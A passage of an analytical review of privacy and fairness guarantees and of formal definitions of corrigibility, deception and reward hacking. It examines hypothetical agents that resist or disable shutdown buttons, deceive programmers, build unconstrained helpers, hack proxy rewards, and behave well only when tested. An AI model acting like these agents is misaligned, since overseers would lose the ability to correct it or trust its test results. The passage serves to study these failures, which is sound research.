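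The protection makes VaultGemma less capable. It answers 11 per cent of the questions correctly on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, compared with 40 per cent for an ordinary Gemma model of the same size. Google says it is about as useful overall as ordinary models from five years earlier. Some of that loss is intended, because the guarantee is meant to prevent the model from learning facts that appear only once in the training data.

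Google DeepMind's product page, *VaultGemma*, omits the announcement's careful wording and tells developers that the model "Helps ensure privacy compliance". The page gives the epsilon and delta and uses the term "sequence-level", but privacy laws such as the EU's protect people, whose data may be spread over any number of sequences. A developer who doesn't know this could overestimate how much the model helps with compliance.

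Google has continued to work on differential privacy since then. Google Research's blog index *Security, Privacy and Abuse Prevention* lists a post from 30 October 2025 on "provably private insights into AI use", about learning how people use AI features on their phones. Such data come from individual people's devices, and Sinha and McKenna recommend protecting each user instead of each sequence in that situation.

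## Surveys of what people take the guarantees to mean

VaultGemma's guarantee protects only stretches of text, not people, but it doesn't mislead anyone who knows that. Whether a guarantee misleads readers therefore depends on what they think it covers. Since about 2019, researchers have surveyed members of the public on what they take privacy and fairness guarantees to mean.

### Who can still see the data

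Much of the confusion about differential privacy concerns when noise is added. In the central model, an organization collects everyone's true data and adds noise only to what it publishes, as the US Census Bureau did for the 2020 census. In the local model, each person's device adds noise before sending anything, as with Apple's emoji data. Published results can have the same epsilon in both models, but a hacker who breaks into the organization's computers, or police with a court order, would get true records in the central model and noisy ones in the local model.

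Cummings, Kaptchuk and Redmiles (2021), in *I need a better description*, collected 76 descriptions of differential privacy from companies, government agencies, news media and academic work. Most didn't indicate which model a system used. The researchers condensed them into six short descriptions, one for each common theme. One calls differential privacy "the gold standard in data privacy and protection", another mentions that Apple and Uber use it, and a third says that people incur "almost no risk" by joining a dataset.

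They then surveyed 1,208 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site that pays people for small online tasks. Each respondent imagined being asked to share either medical records with a research charity or their salary with a pay transparency group. Most read one of the six descriptions, and a control group read none. Everyone then judged whether each of six disclosures could happen, such as a hacker or the police obtaining their information.

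Every description made people more confident that they were safe from at least one kind of disclosure. The "almost no risk" description multiplied the odds that someone would rule out a leak to hackers by 2.6, and a leak to the police by 1.9. For example, if 20 per cent of people would otherwise have ruled out a leak to hackers, 39 per cent would do so with this description. Of the 36 combinations of description and disclosure, 18 showed a statistically significant rise in confidence, and chance alone would produce about two.

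These higher expectations are correct for a local system, but for a typical central system they are correct only about published charts, the one disclosure of the six that it prevents. Overall, respondents were right about roughly half of the disclosures if the system was central and fewer than half if it was local, which is about as well as they would have done by guessing. In a companion survey of 1,216 workers, 60 per cent wanted to know whether other organizations could get their information and 52 per cent asked about hackers, but fewer than half (41 per cent) asked about published charts, the disclosure that a typical central system prevents.

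People can also expect less protection than a guarantee gives. Smart, Sood and Vaccaro (2022), in *Understanding Risks of Privacy Theater with Differential Privacy*, told participants in large online surveys that they wanted to collect their browsing histories. Software would record which of 200 websites each participant had visited, then change some of the answers at random before anything left the browser. No data was collected, but participants believed they were really choosing whether to share it. They felt they understood the explanations well, yet did badly on questions about them. A surprisingly large number didn't realise that the random changes protected them from everyone who saw the data, not only from hackers.

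The researchers wanted to know whether vague explanations could persuade people to share data with almost no protection. The total epsilon was 920 when the software changed only 1 per cent of the answers, and below 10 when it changed 49 per cent. But the explanations made little difference to what people did. Fewer than a quarter of participants changed their minds after reading about the protection, and many had decided for other reasons, such as trusting the researchers or feeling they had "nothing to hide". Cummings and colleagues also found that none of their six descriptions made people more willing to share. A misleading description can evidently give people a false belief without changing their decision, at least about whether to share data with researchers or a charity.

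### Explanations that worked, and explanations that felt as if they did

In *Models Matter* (2024), Smart, Nanayakkara and colleagues looked for better ways to explain the two models. In their first 24 interviews, two of the four people who saw a diagram of the central model said that its privacy barrier would keep hackers out, even though the diagram put the hackers on the same side of the barrier as the raw data. The researchers replaced the diagrams with a label modelled on food nutrition labels. It shows whether hackers, police, employees, partner organizations and readers of published charts could each see a person's information.

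They tested the label against several written explanations on 698 people recruited through Prolific, another site for online studies. Out of five questions, respondents who saw the label got about one more right than those who read the best text from earlier research. Describing how the noise works, or comparing it to a disguise, did not significantly improve understanding. Combining those two texts made people feel they understood better, but their answers were no more accurate. Over the whole survey, how well people felt they understood had almost no correlation with how well they actually did (0.085, where 1 is a perfect correlation). A company that asks its users whether an explanation is clear will therefore learn very little about whether they understood it.

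The label succeeded partly because it contained the answers to the questions. The researchers acknowledge this but reply that these are the facts people need, which seems fair. A more serious problem is that the label for the local model states without qualification that hackers "will not be able to see your information", which is a reasonable simplification only when epsilon is small. The same label would create false assurance on a system with an epsilon of 16 a day. The researchers warn that a large epsilon or faulty code would make their labels misleading.

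Nanayakkara, Smart and colleagues (2023), in *What Are the Chances?*, tried to explain epsilon itself, to 963 people on Prolific. Respondents imagined that their company was asking staff whether they felt supported by their manager. They wanted to answer no, and the manager might retaliate. The manager would see only the number of "no" answers, with noise added. In the worst case, the manager already knows that everybody else will say yes, so the true number is either 0 or 1, and the natural guess is that the employee complained whenever the published number is above ½. With the noise in this study, the chance of that guess when the employee did complain is

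1 − ½ × e^(−ε/2).

Some respondents read the resulting odds in words, for one of four values of epsilon:

| ε | Reports out of 100 that point to you if you take part | Reports out of 100 that point to you if you stay out |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52 | 48 |
| 0.5 | 61 | 39 |
| 2 | 82 | 18 |
| 4 | 93 | 7 |

A second group saw the same odds with a picture of 100 small icons. A third saw ten sample reports, five for each choice, and had to work out the risk from them. The researchers then asked whether honesty made the manager more likely to suspect the respondent, and whether it made suspicion more than twice as likely. Compared with the sample reports, the explanation in words multiplied the odds of a better score by 4.7, and the icons by 7.6. The test also favored these two explanations because they gave respondents the two numbers they had to compare.

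The sample reports were the hardest to understand but persuaded the most people. Compared with a standard explanation that leaves out epsilon, they nearly quadrupled the odds of sharing data, while the other two formats roughly doubled them. An organization that chose its explanation by how many people agreed to take part would therefore have picked the one that was hardest to understand. Respondents still reacted to epsilon in the right direction. Each additional unit reduced the odds of sharing by about a fifth, so the odds at ε = 4 were less than half of those at ε = 0.1.

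### Fairness rules

Most fairness measures compare two percentages, so they look easier to explain than epsilon. In *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics*, Saha, Schumann and colleagues (2020) tested how well two online samples of American adults understood such measures. The first study, with 147 people, covered only demographic parity. In the hiring version, participants read that women's share of job offers must equal their share of applicants. They answered nine questions, such as whether the rule always lets a manager make offers only to the most qualified applicants. It doesn't, because the best candidates might all be women. The average score was 6.2, and guessing would have earned about 4.

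When asked, 57 of 146 participants said that they had relied wholly or partly on their own ideas of fairness instead of the stated rule, and they scored more than two points lower than the rest. This is close to false assurance, in which a reader hears that a system follows a fairness rule and assumes that it is fair in the reader's own sense of the word.

The second study tested 349 people on demographic parity, equalized odds, and rules that equalize only false positive or only false negative rates. The average score was 53 per cent, which isn't much better than guessing, since most questions had two possible answers. Participants had the most trouble with equal false negative rates. In hiring, that rule concerns qualified applicants who don't get an offer, and several participants couldn't see why a company would turn down qualified people. Participants' confidence in their own understanding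 was moderately related to their scores in the first study, but unrelated in the second.

People who understood the rules better also liked them less. In the first study, those who disagreed with demographic parity averaged 7.0 out of 9 on comprehension, and those who agreed with it averaged 5.5. The second study found only a very weak tendency in the same direction (a correlation of −0.11). Saha and colleagues suggest that people who understand a rule also see its tradeoffs. They also worry that people who don't understand a rule won't object to it. The evidence for either explanation is thin, because the studies measured opinion and understanding at the same time and can't show that one affected the other. The second study's scores are also rough, because the researchers had to discard questions that didn't fit with the others, which left only four for the false negative rule.

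Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, tested definitions of fairness without explaining them to participants. They showed each person up to 20 pairs of imaginary algorithms and asked which one in each pair was more discriminatory. Each pair came with the race, sex and actual outcomes of ten people, and each algorithm's predictions for them. A program chose the pairs and calculated which of four definitions best matched the person's answers: demographic parity, equal accuracy, equal false negative rates or equal false discovery rates. One group of 100 Mechanical Turk workers judged predictions of crime, and another 100 judged predictions of skin cancer. Demographic parity was the best match for 80 per cent of the crime group and 73 per cent of the skin cancer group, and no other definition was the best match for more than 4 per cent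 of either.

The result is less decisive than those percentages make it seem. The four definitions did not include equal false positive rates, the measure at the centre of ProPublica's complaint about COMPAS. In a version that included it and left out demographic parity, most people's answers didn't clearly match any definition. Participants may also have favoured demographic parity because it was the easiest to check, since it doesn't require comparing predictions with outcomes. To test this, the researchers gave people the calculated gaps for all four definitions. In the crime scenario, 17 of 20 participants' answers still matched demographic parity, but in the cancer scenario only 9 of 20 did, which the paper wrongly calls a majority.

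The popularity of demographic parity in this experiment seems to conflict with Saha and colleagues' finding that people who understood it tended to dislike it. The results probably differ because both algorithms in each of Srivastava and colleagues' pairs were equally accurate, so equality appeared to have no downside, whereas Saha and colleagues' questions drew attention to the downside. Srivastava and colleagues also asked people to choose among algorithms that differed in accuracy. One was right for 89 per cent of women and 99 per cent of men, and another was right for 86 per cent of each. The second is a case of levelling down, because it is less accurate for both sexes. People put more weight on accuracy when the algorithm predicted skin cancer than when it predicted the severity of flu.

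*Where Is the Normative Proof?* (2020) objects that studies of this kind treat ordinary people's judgements as the truth about fairness. This is a good reason not to choose a legal standard by survey, but it matters less for false assurance, which depends on what people think they have been promised. If most people take "fair" to mean similar predictions for each group, a vendor who calls a calibrated score fair will mislead many of them, even if calibration is a good standard.

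### From the public to engineers and regulators

All the samples with reported details came from online panels in the United States. Cummings and colleagues say that Mechanical Turk represents the privacy attitudes of Americans aged 18 to 50 with some college education, but not those of older or less educated people. In Saha and colleagues' second study, 43 per cent of participants had a degree, compared with 29 per cent of the population, and having a degree added 14 percentage points to a person's score compared with not finishing high school. The public probably understands these guarantees less well than the surveys suggest.

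People's choices in imaginary situations may also differ from their real ones. In one study, explanations of epsilon had large effects on sharing when people imagined a vindictive manager. In another, explanations had hardly any effect when people thought researchers were about to collect their browsing history. The studies also differed in other ways, so the contrast doesn't prove that imaginary choices exaggerate the effect.

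The larger gap is between survey respondents and the professionals who rely on these guarantees, such as an engineer choosing a model or an official approving a welfare algorithm. Cyffers argues that users shouldn't have to interpret a privacy measure because experts can do the calculations. On that view, it matters much more whether experts and officials understand the measure than whether users do. These professionals have more training and can ask for documents, but a budget or deadline may also make them welcome a reassuring answer. Surveys of the public can't measure the combined effect of these influences.

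Some studies look at professionals directly, such as *Having Confidence in My Confidence Intervals* (2025), which examines how data users work with privacy-protected Wikipedia data. Others concern what to tell such readers. *We Need a Standard* (2025) asked specialists in differential privacy what a privacy label should disclose. It reports agreement on epsilon, delta and other measures of privacy loss, and one specialist called epsilon "a Rosetta Stone" for comparing versions of the definition. Such a label would help other specialists, whereas members of the public benefited from one that listed who could see their data. *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* (2025) points out that a regulator may need to distinguish between guarantees without the background to read the definitions. It therefore offers separate explanations for technical and non-technical readers,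 based on how far an attacker's beliefs about a person could shift.

Some readers have a different harm in mind from the one a guarantee covers, so better explanations won't settle every misunderstanding. According to *Centering Policy and Practice* (2024), differential privacy treats risk as relative, individual and worst-case, and the people affected may think of it differently. For instance, a health official who worries that a survey will stigmatize a whole village could understand the definition perfectly and still find that it doesn't address this worry.

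None of these studies asked how people interpret robustness certificates or claims that an AI system is safe, so they can't confirm the warning that certificates for classifiers will lead to "security theatre". The closest parallel they mention is the padlock that Google's Chrome browser used to show beside web addresses to indicate a secure connection. *Models Matter* recounts that some users thought the padlock meant the website itself was safe, and that Google moved away from the symbol because of concerns that people trusted it too much.

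## Formal definitions of alignment properties and their counterexamples

To prove that an AI system is honest, or safe to correct, researchers must first define that property. Since about 2010 they have proposed several such definitions, most of them for idealized agents. An idealized agent has a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome, and always picks the action with the highest expected utility.

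Much of this work concerns corrigibility, an AI system's readiness to let people correct it or shut it down. An agent with almost any goal has a reason to resist shutdown, because it can do little to achieve that goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) quotes co-author Stuart Russell's line that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead.

### Utility indifference

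*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) imagines an AI whose motives nobody fully understands, and a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy the AI at the first sign of trouble. The threat doesn't make people safe, because the AI can interfere with the explosives or the person. Armstrong proposed making the AI indifferent to the threat, so that it would have no reason to interfere.

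Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, turned this into a problem about a shutdown button. They wanted a utility function that would make an agent do the following:

- shut down when somebody presses the button
- make no attempt to prevent a press
- make no attempt to cause one
- build other agents only if those agents also obey shutdown commands
- otherwise pursue its normal goal

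A fixed payoff for shutting down doesn't reliably remove an agent's incentive to influence whether its programmers press the shutdown button. Suppose normal operation is worth 10 to the agent, and the programmers have a 50 per cent chance of pressing the button. If shutdown is worth 0, the agent's expected payoff is 5. By giving up 1 unit of normal value to deceive the programmers, it could cut the chance of a press to 10 per cent and raise its expected payoff to 8.1. If shutdown is worth 20, the expected payoff is 15, and the agent could raise it to 18.9 by giving up 1 unit to alarm the programmers, increasing the chance of a press to 90 per cent. A shutdown payoff of exactly 10 removes both incentives, but only until the value of normal operation changes, for example if the agent wins a lottery.

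Utility indifference adjusts the payoff automatically. Let U_N be the normal utility function and U_S one that rewards a safe shutdown. The agent takes an action a and then sees whether anyone has pressed the button. Its overall utility is

U = U_N if nobody presses the button,

U = U_S + f(a) if somebody does,

where f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a].

E stands for expected value. The first part of f compensates the agent for what it would have gained by staying on, and the second cancels what it expects to get from the shutdown. Each action then has the same expected utility with or without a press. Soares and colleagues prove that this agent shuts down when it sees a press, and that it won't give up any normal value, however little, to change the chance of a press.

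That theorem also means the agent won't pay anything to keep the button effective. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that writes the control software for heavy machinery on a building site. With invented numbers, its choice might look like this:

| | Machinery that stops on command | Machinery that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Value if nobody presses | 100 | 101 |
| Value if somebody presses, before the correction | 0 | −1,000 |
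| Correction, f(a) | 100 | 1,101 |
| Value if somebody presses, after the correction | 100 | 101 |

The agent picks the machinery that can't be stopped, even if the shutdown button is 99 per cent likely to be pressed, because the correction term offsets the damage in its utility calculation. Soares and colleagues prove that this happens no matter how small the saving or how great the harm.

A second flaw is that the agent behaves exactly as if it were sure that nobody would press the button, up until the button can be pressed. Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so just watching the toss is worth 5. But the agent could first build an arm that presses the button on tails. The button would then stay unpressed only if the coin landed heads, so the plan's value under the formula is 10, although the arm has no effect on the coin. An agent like this might take wild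 gambles and arrange its own shutdown whenever they fail. If it couldn't reach the button, it might commit itself to doing damage after every bad outcome, so that people would press it.

Soares and colleagues think the second flaw may be fixable if the agent reasons about what the arm would cause and ignores what an unpressed button would indicate. They consider the first flaw harder to fix because the method depends on the refund. Armstrong's own version avoids the first flaw, but the resulting agent acts as if it held false beliefs and accepts bad bets. Indifference could still be useful for a system that can't build successors or modify its own wiring, since people would then maintain the button.

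*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein, 2024) proposes giving an AI the goal of being shut down. Soares and colleagues had warned that such an agent might do harm to provoke people into switching it off. Goldstein thinks this problem is less serious than it seems, because an AI that can reach its own off-button will press it. An AI that worked out how to escape human control would therefore use that ability to turn itself off.

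### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues took a different approach, in which the AI accepts correction because it is unsure what people want. In their game a robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, a human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The action has a value U to the human, which the robot doesn't know, and switching off is worth 0. The robot's incentive to wait is

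Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0),

where π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action of value U. The first term is what the robot expects from waiting, and the second is the better of acting and switching off.

Suppose the robot assigns probability 0.6 to the action being worth +10 and 0.4 to it being worth −10. Acting immediately is worth 6 − 4 = 2. Deferring to a human who judges perfectly is worth 6, because the human allows the action if it is good and blocks it if it is bad, so Δ is 6 − 2 = 4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a rational human Δ is never negative, and that it is positive whenever the robot assigns some probability to the action being good and some to it being bad. The robot needs no special rule about obedience, because the human's decision gives it information about its own goal.

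Now suppose the human makes the wrong decision 40 per cent of the time. A good action goes ahead with probability 0.6, which adds 0.6 × 0.6 × 10 = 3.6. A bad one goes ahead with probability 0.4, which subtracts 0.4 × 0.4 × 10 = 1.6. Deferring is then worth 2, the same as acting, and if the human errs more often than that, the robot does better by disabling the switch.

With these payoffs, the robot gains by deferring only if the human's error rate is lower than the robot's estimate of the chance that its action is bad. A robot that was 95 per cent sure of its action would override anyone who erred more than 5 per cent of the time. The incentive to defer therefore shrinks as the robot becomes more confident, whether or not that confidence is justified.

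Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this, and point out that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child a big red off switch. They also model human error more favourably than a flat 40 per cent. Their human makes most mistakes when little is at stake, and allows an action with probability

π(U) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−U/β)),

where a larger β means a less reliable human. At β = 5, the human allows 88 per cent of actions worth +10 and 12 per cent of those worth −10, but only 55 per cent of those worth +1. In the example above, deferring to this human is worth 4.8, well above the 2 for acting.

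Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that deliberately keeping the robot uncertain about which action is best makes it less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same tradeoff: a robot that is too certain has less reason to let an irrational human switch it off, and one that is too uncertain is too inefficient to be worth having.

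The result also assumes that the robot can get information only from the human. If it has other sources, its best option may be to disable its switch, learn what it needs from them and then decide. The result also depends on what each side can see. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) cites a later version of the game in which giving the human more information can make the robot less inclined to wait.

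### An AI with the wrong model of the human

The guarantee for a rational human assumes that the robot's beliefs about human values, though possibly incomplete, are correct. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens when they are wrong. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a framework in which an AI learns what a person wants from the person's actions.

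In Carey's game, an AI can take a safe route worth 1 to the human, or a risky route that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. Only the human knows which, and the human recommends a route. There is a 10 per cent chance that a programmer has put a wrong sign in the AI's reward function, so that it values the −50 outcome at +54. The faulty AI then values the risky route at either 2 or 54, both more than 1, so it takes that route whatever the human recommends. It is uncertain which outcome the risky route would have but has no doubt about the sign, so the human's recommendation can't correct the mistake.

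The disaster happens 5 per cent of the time and lowers the human's expected utility by 2.5. No other outcome is worth more than 2, so the human loses on average however good the orders are. A shutdown button on the risky route doesn't help, because the faulty AI expects to gain by ignoring it.

Carey then tries some repairs. Hard-coding the AI to obey a shutdown order works at first. The human recommends the safe route and orders a shutdown if the AI takes the risky one, which is worth 0.9 on average. But the faulty version of the AI avoids the point where the button works if it can reach its destination another way. Giving the AI a large reward for shutting down also fails, because even a correctly programmed AI then shuts down and achieves nothing.

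A simple form of utility indifference gives the AI, if it shuts down, the utility it would otherwise have gained from that point on. This works only if bypassing the shutdown button lowers the AI's utility. If bypassing it brings even a tiny gain, for instance because the AI can reuse the button's parts, the AI will bypass it.

A defender of the off-switch game could reply that a well-designed AI would also be unsure about its own reward code. Carey answers that the AI would have to be unsure about everything that could matter, and that nobody can compute with beliefs that broad. Carey's objection is strong because people want a shutdown button for situations where something else has already gone wrong. He would prefer a button that relies on one small, verified module, which is similar to the proposals for guaranteed safe AI but less ambitious.

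### Impact penalties

An AI that pursues a goal may damage things that nobody thought to mention. A robot told to cross a room quickly might knock over a vase. Impact penalties address this worry without a list of everything people value. Attainable utility preservation, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli introduced in 2020, penalizes an agent for changing how well it could pursue a set of other goals. In a simple form, the agent maximizes

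R(s, a) − (λ ÷ k) × Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, nothing)|.

R is the ordinary reward for taking action a in state s. Q_i measures how well the agent could do from then on at the i-th of k auxiliary goals. The penalty, scaled by λ, compares each action with doing nothing.

Suppose the direct path across the room is worth 5 but breaks the vase, and the longer path is worth 4. The auxiliary goals are polishing the vase and winding a clock, and the robot could score 10 on each if it did nothing. Breaking the vase lowers the first score to 0, so the average change across the two goals is 5. With λ = 0.5, the penalty is 2.5, which reduces the value of the direct path to 2.5, so the robot takes the longer path. The penalty also applies when an action raises an auxiliary score, which discourages the robot from collecting tools or powers it doesn't need.

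Armstrong objected in a series of forum posts in 2020 that the formula measures only what the agent itself could do. The robot could build a second robot and program it to pursue the original reward by any means that left the first robot's abilities exactly as they would have been if the first robot had done nothing. The second robot would then guard the one vase and the clock, refuse all orders from the first, and smash whatever else was in its way. The first robot would have neither gained nor lost power, so its penalty would be zero once construction was finished.

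The best reply to this counterexample is that it requires an agent able to build a capable helper. Agents couldn't do this in the small simulated worlds where Turner and colleagues tested the method, and the penalty prevented side effects there even with randomly chosen auxiliary goals. A designer could forbid more capable systems from building other agents, but the rule would need a definition of "agent" that covers a script, a hired contractor and a modified copy of the AI. A gap in that definition would bring the problem back.

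### Unhackable rewards

Developers usually train an AI on a proxy for what they want, and worry that it will raise the proxy while lowering the real thing. In 2022 Joar Skalse and colleagues gave this worry an exact form. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and J is the expected total reward that it earns. A proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) but J_true(π′) < J_true(π).

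If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and no improvement on it can make things worse. The definition looks like what a cautious developer would want, but almost nothing satisfies it. Imagine a robot that has time to clean one room:

| | Kitchen | Bedroom | Attic |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Proxy | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The proxy ranks the rooms correctly. But a robot that always cleans the bedroom scores 2 in true value and 1 on the proxy, while one that tosses a coin to choose between the kitchen and the attic averages 1.5 on both. Switching from the first policy to the second raises the proxy and lowers the true value, so the proxy is hackable.

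Skalse and colleagues prove that if the agent may use any stochastic policy (one that can involve chance), a proxy is unhackable only in two trivial cases: when it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or when one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score. This is because expected reward depends linearly on how often the agent takes each action in each state. Unless the two rewards increase in exactly the same direction, some small change of policy raises one and lowers the other.

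Here the criterion is too strict, the opposite of the problem with utility indifference. It also makes no distinction between small and large losses. A proxy that assigns 3.001, 2 and 0 to the three rooms fails too, although no improvement on that proxy could reduce true value by as much as 0.001. A proxy that scores every policy the same passes, though it gives the robot no guidance, much as a forecaster who always says 50 per cent can be calibrated.

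Skalse and colleagues also show that useful unhackable proxies exist if the agent is limited to deterministic policies or to a finite list of policies. A developer choosing among ten finished models could therefore have such a proxy. The result does not apply to training, which adjusts a model's probabilities continuously. For training, a limit on how much true value the agent could lose would be more informative than a pass-or-fail verdict.

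### A definition of deception

Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues proposed a formal definition of deception in 2023, for agents that influence each other's decisions. One agent deceives another about a claim if all of the following are true:

- The first agent intentionally causes the second one's decision.
- The second agent believes the claim, and the claim is false.
- The first agent doesn't believe it.

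Ward and colleagues define belief and intention by behaviour, to avoid guessing about an AI's inner life. Roughly, an agent believes a claim if it acts as it would after observing that the claim was true, and would act differently after observing that it was false. An agent intends an outcome if the outcome is part of its reason for acting. The test is whether some other action would be at least as good for the agent if the outcome were guaranteed anyway. A sales program that invents a rival bidder to get a customer to buy meets every condition. If the sale were certain, the program would not need to invent the rival.

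The paper's main theorem gives conditions that a diagram of causes and incentives must meet for deception to be possible, so a designer can sometimes rule deception out by changing what an agent has an incentive to influence. In experiments, applying these results reduced deception in game-playing agents and language models.

The definition of deception excludes much behavior that can hurt people. An AI that states a falsehood and also acts on it counts as mistaken, not deceptive. If a language model makes up a birthday because a date is the likely next piece of text, it does not choose the date to influence the reader's decision, so it lacks the intention the definition requires. A drug dose made up in the same way would also be excluded, even if it harmed a patient who took it. The definition also excludes keeping someone ignorant without giving them a false belief.

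Ward and colleagues can fairly reply that they set out to define deception, which philosophers and ordinary speakers also distinguish from error. Because their definition concerns what the listener ends up believing, it can also cover true but misleading statements, which a fact-checker would miss. A developer would give false assurance by showing that a model never deceives and letting customers conclude that they could rely on its answers.

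### Nayebi's provably corrigible agent

Nayebi combines several of these ideas in one design. The agent has five separate measures of its conduct, called heads, and maximizes their weighted sum:

U = α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅.

- U₁ (deference) is +1 if the agent proposes an action and waits for a human, and −1 if it acts or switches itself off unasked.
- U₂ (switch access) is 0, or negative if the agent changes the chance that its off switch works.
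- U₃ (truthfulness) is +1 if every sentence the agent utters is true, and −1 otherwise.
- U₄ (low impact) is a penalty modelled on attainable utility preservation.
- U₅ (task) is ordinary usefulness, between −B and B.

The weights must be far enough apart for safety to outweigh usefulness. If B is 1 and no impact penalty is smaller than 0.5, weights of 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1 are enough. An agent that waits then scores at least 10 − 6 − 5 − 1 = −2 in a round, while one that acts without permission scores at most −10 + 6 + 1 = −3.

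Nayebi proves that the best policy in a one-round version of the off-switch game always waits for permission, leaves the switch alone, says only true things, minimizes its impact and, within those limits, does its task as well as it can. Unlike the agent in the original game, this agent defers even to an unreliable human, no matter how confident the agent is. The theorem requires that the utility functions for these five goals measure what they are supposed to measure.

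Deference follows almost directly from the design, since an agent that gets enough reward for waiting will wait. In 2015, Soares and colleagues argued against adding penalties to an agent that has a motive to misbehave, because the agent then has reason to look for misbehaviour the penalty doesn't cover. They compared this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element.

Nayebi's truthfulness head has a gap of this kind. The agent sends whichever true, low-impact message leads to the highest expected task score, given how the human will respond. If the task head is slightly wrong, that message might be "the code passed every test I ran" when the agent ran only one test. The truthfulness head would give this message its maximum score, even though it could count as deception under Ward and colleagues' definition.

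As printed, the switch-access head can't detect a broken switch. The switch counts as working if a human's "off" leads to one of the "agent-off" states, but the paper defines those states to include every state that follows a human's "off". Even if someone cuts the wires and the AI keeps running, the resulting state counts as "agent-off", so U₂ is always 0 whether or not the switch works. The one-round theorem still holds, because waiting never damages the switch in that game, and a separate definition of "off" would fix the head.

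Nayebi also proves that no single reward can make an agent fully corrigible in every environment of a class that includes the option of replacing the agent's rewards with a higher constant. The five heads also add up to a single reward, but the later theorems avoid this problem because no action in their games can rewrite the rewards.

Nayebi shows that a corrigible agent can still do harm. Suppose an action is worth −2, switching off is worth −1, and the human approves everything. The agent asks permission, tells the truth, gets approval and takes the harmful action. To guarantee a net benefit to people, Nayebi assumes that the human switches the agent off whenever the action looks worse than shutdown, and that shutdown itself is not harmful on average. So the agent's deference no longer depends on the human being competent, but the benefit of that deference still does.

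A real system would have to learn the heads from data, and would get them slightly wrong. Nayebi proves that the chance of a safety failure in one round is at most C × ε, where ε combines errors in the heads and in planning, and C depends on the weights. The paper's abstract describes the errors as mean squared errors, which are averages, but the theorem makes the much stronger assumption that the error in the total stays below a limit in every possible situation. With the weights above, C is 3.2. If planning is perfect and the total is never off by more than 0.05, on a scale from −29 to 17, the theorem allows a failure probability of up to 64 per cent. Wider gaps between the weights would lower that figure.

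Over several rounds the guarantee becomes very weak. Nayebi's agent discounts the future, so a reward one round later counts for a fraction γ of a reward now. According to the appendix, suitable weights exist for γ up to a third in the best case, and for larger γ the proposal relies on clipping rewards. The printed conditions are stricter. They require the fourth head's safety margin to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of all the weights. The margin is at most α₄ and the sum is more than 4α₄, so γ must be below one ninth.

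At γ = 0.1, the upper limit on the failure probability is 111 times as large for three rounds as for one, and 11,111 times as large for five. Another part of the theorem covers gradual loss of control, scored from 0 to 1. Even if no safety failure occurs, the theorem's upper limit on the chance of this score passing 0.9 within 100 rounds is 99.6 per cent.

The many-round version also covers agents that create other agents, the case in which utility indifference failed, but only by assuming that any new agent inherits the same five heads. Nayebi proves that if an attacker can alter an agent, no program can always decide whether the altered agent will ever misbehave. The proof uses an agent that does something catastrophic if and only if some other program eventually stops. A perfect safety checker would then solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved unsolvable in 1936. Nayebi argues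 that checking a limited number of steps is feasible, but this doesn't rule out misbehavior in later steps.

Nayebi thinks the design turns corrigibility into the ordinary machine-learning problem of measuring each head accurately. He suggests ways to do this, such as scoring truthfulness with factual questions, but says that the honesty and impact measures work for chats of about 4,000 tokens and that agents that use tools for hours will need much more data. Separate heads help because a developer can examine each measurement by itself. But most of the original worry about deception, side effects and disobedience is now about whether those measurements are accurate, and the theorems don't help with that.

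### Criteria based on observed behaviour

Nobody can simply read off the utility function or intentions of a large language model. Developers mostly rely on behavioural tests, in which a model passes if it behaves acceptably on a set of prompts or tasks. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, asks what a pass can establish. Let θ stand for a complete description of how a system would behave in every situation. Two descriptions θ and θ′ are normatively indistinguishable under a test if

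P_θ(D) = P_θ′(D) for every set of results D that the test could produce.

Santos-Grueiro proves that a test can't tell an aligned system from a misaligned one if the test covers finitely many situations, systems may react to clues that they are being tested, and two systems exist that behave alike in the test but differently elsewhere. The third assumption is nearly the same as the conclusion, and the result would hold even if no system could recognize a test. Santos-Grueiro presents the result as a conditional limit on what people can infer and doesn't claim that testing is useless. Tests still find failures and show how a system behaves in the conditions they cover.

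The paper's example is a robot that must cross a bridge over lava. In all 1,000 test layouts the bridge has blue guardrails, but in real use only half the bridges do. One robot always avoids the lava. Another has learned to follow the guardrails and gets lost without them. A third tries to save steps, so it takes the safe path where it sees plenty of guardrails and a dangerous shortcut where it doesn't. All three pass every test, so the tests can't even distinguish the second robot, which is fragile, from the third, which behaves well only under test conditions.

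Santos-Grueiro also derives a more encouraging result. A system can behave differently in tests only to the extent that it can tell them from real use:

V ≤ √(2 × I).

V is the largest difference in any behaviour's probability between the two settings, and I is the information (in natural units) that the system's observations carry about which setting it is in. With guardrails in every test and on half the real bridges, I is about 0.22, so the difference can be at most 66 percentage points. The third robot's actual difference is 50 points, because it takes the shortcut on half the real bridges and never in a test. If 95 per cent of real bridges had guardrails, the limit would fall to 19 points and the robot's actual difference to 5. Making tests resemble real use therefore gives some protection even against a system that looks for differences between them, though failing on 5 per cent of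 real crossings is still a high failure rate.

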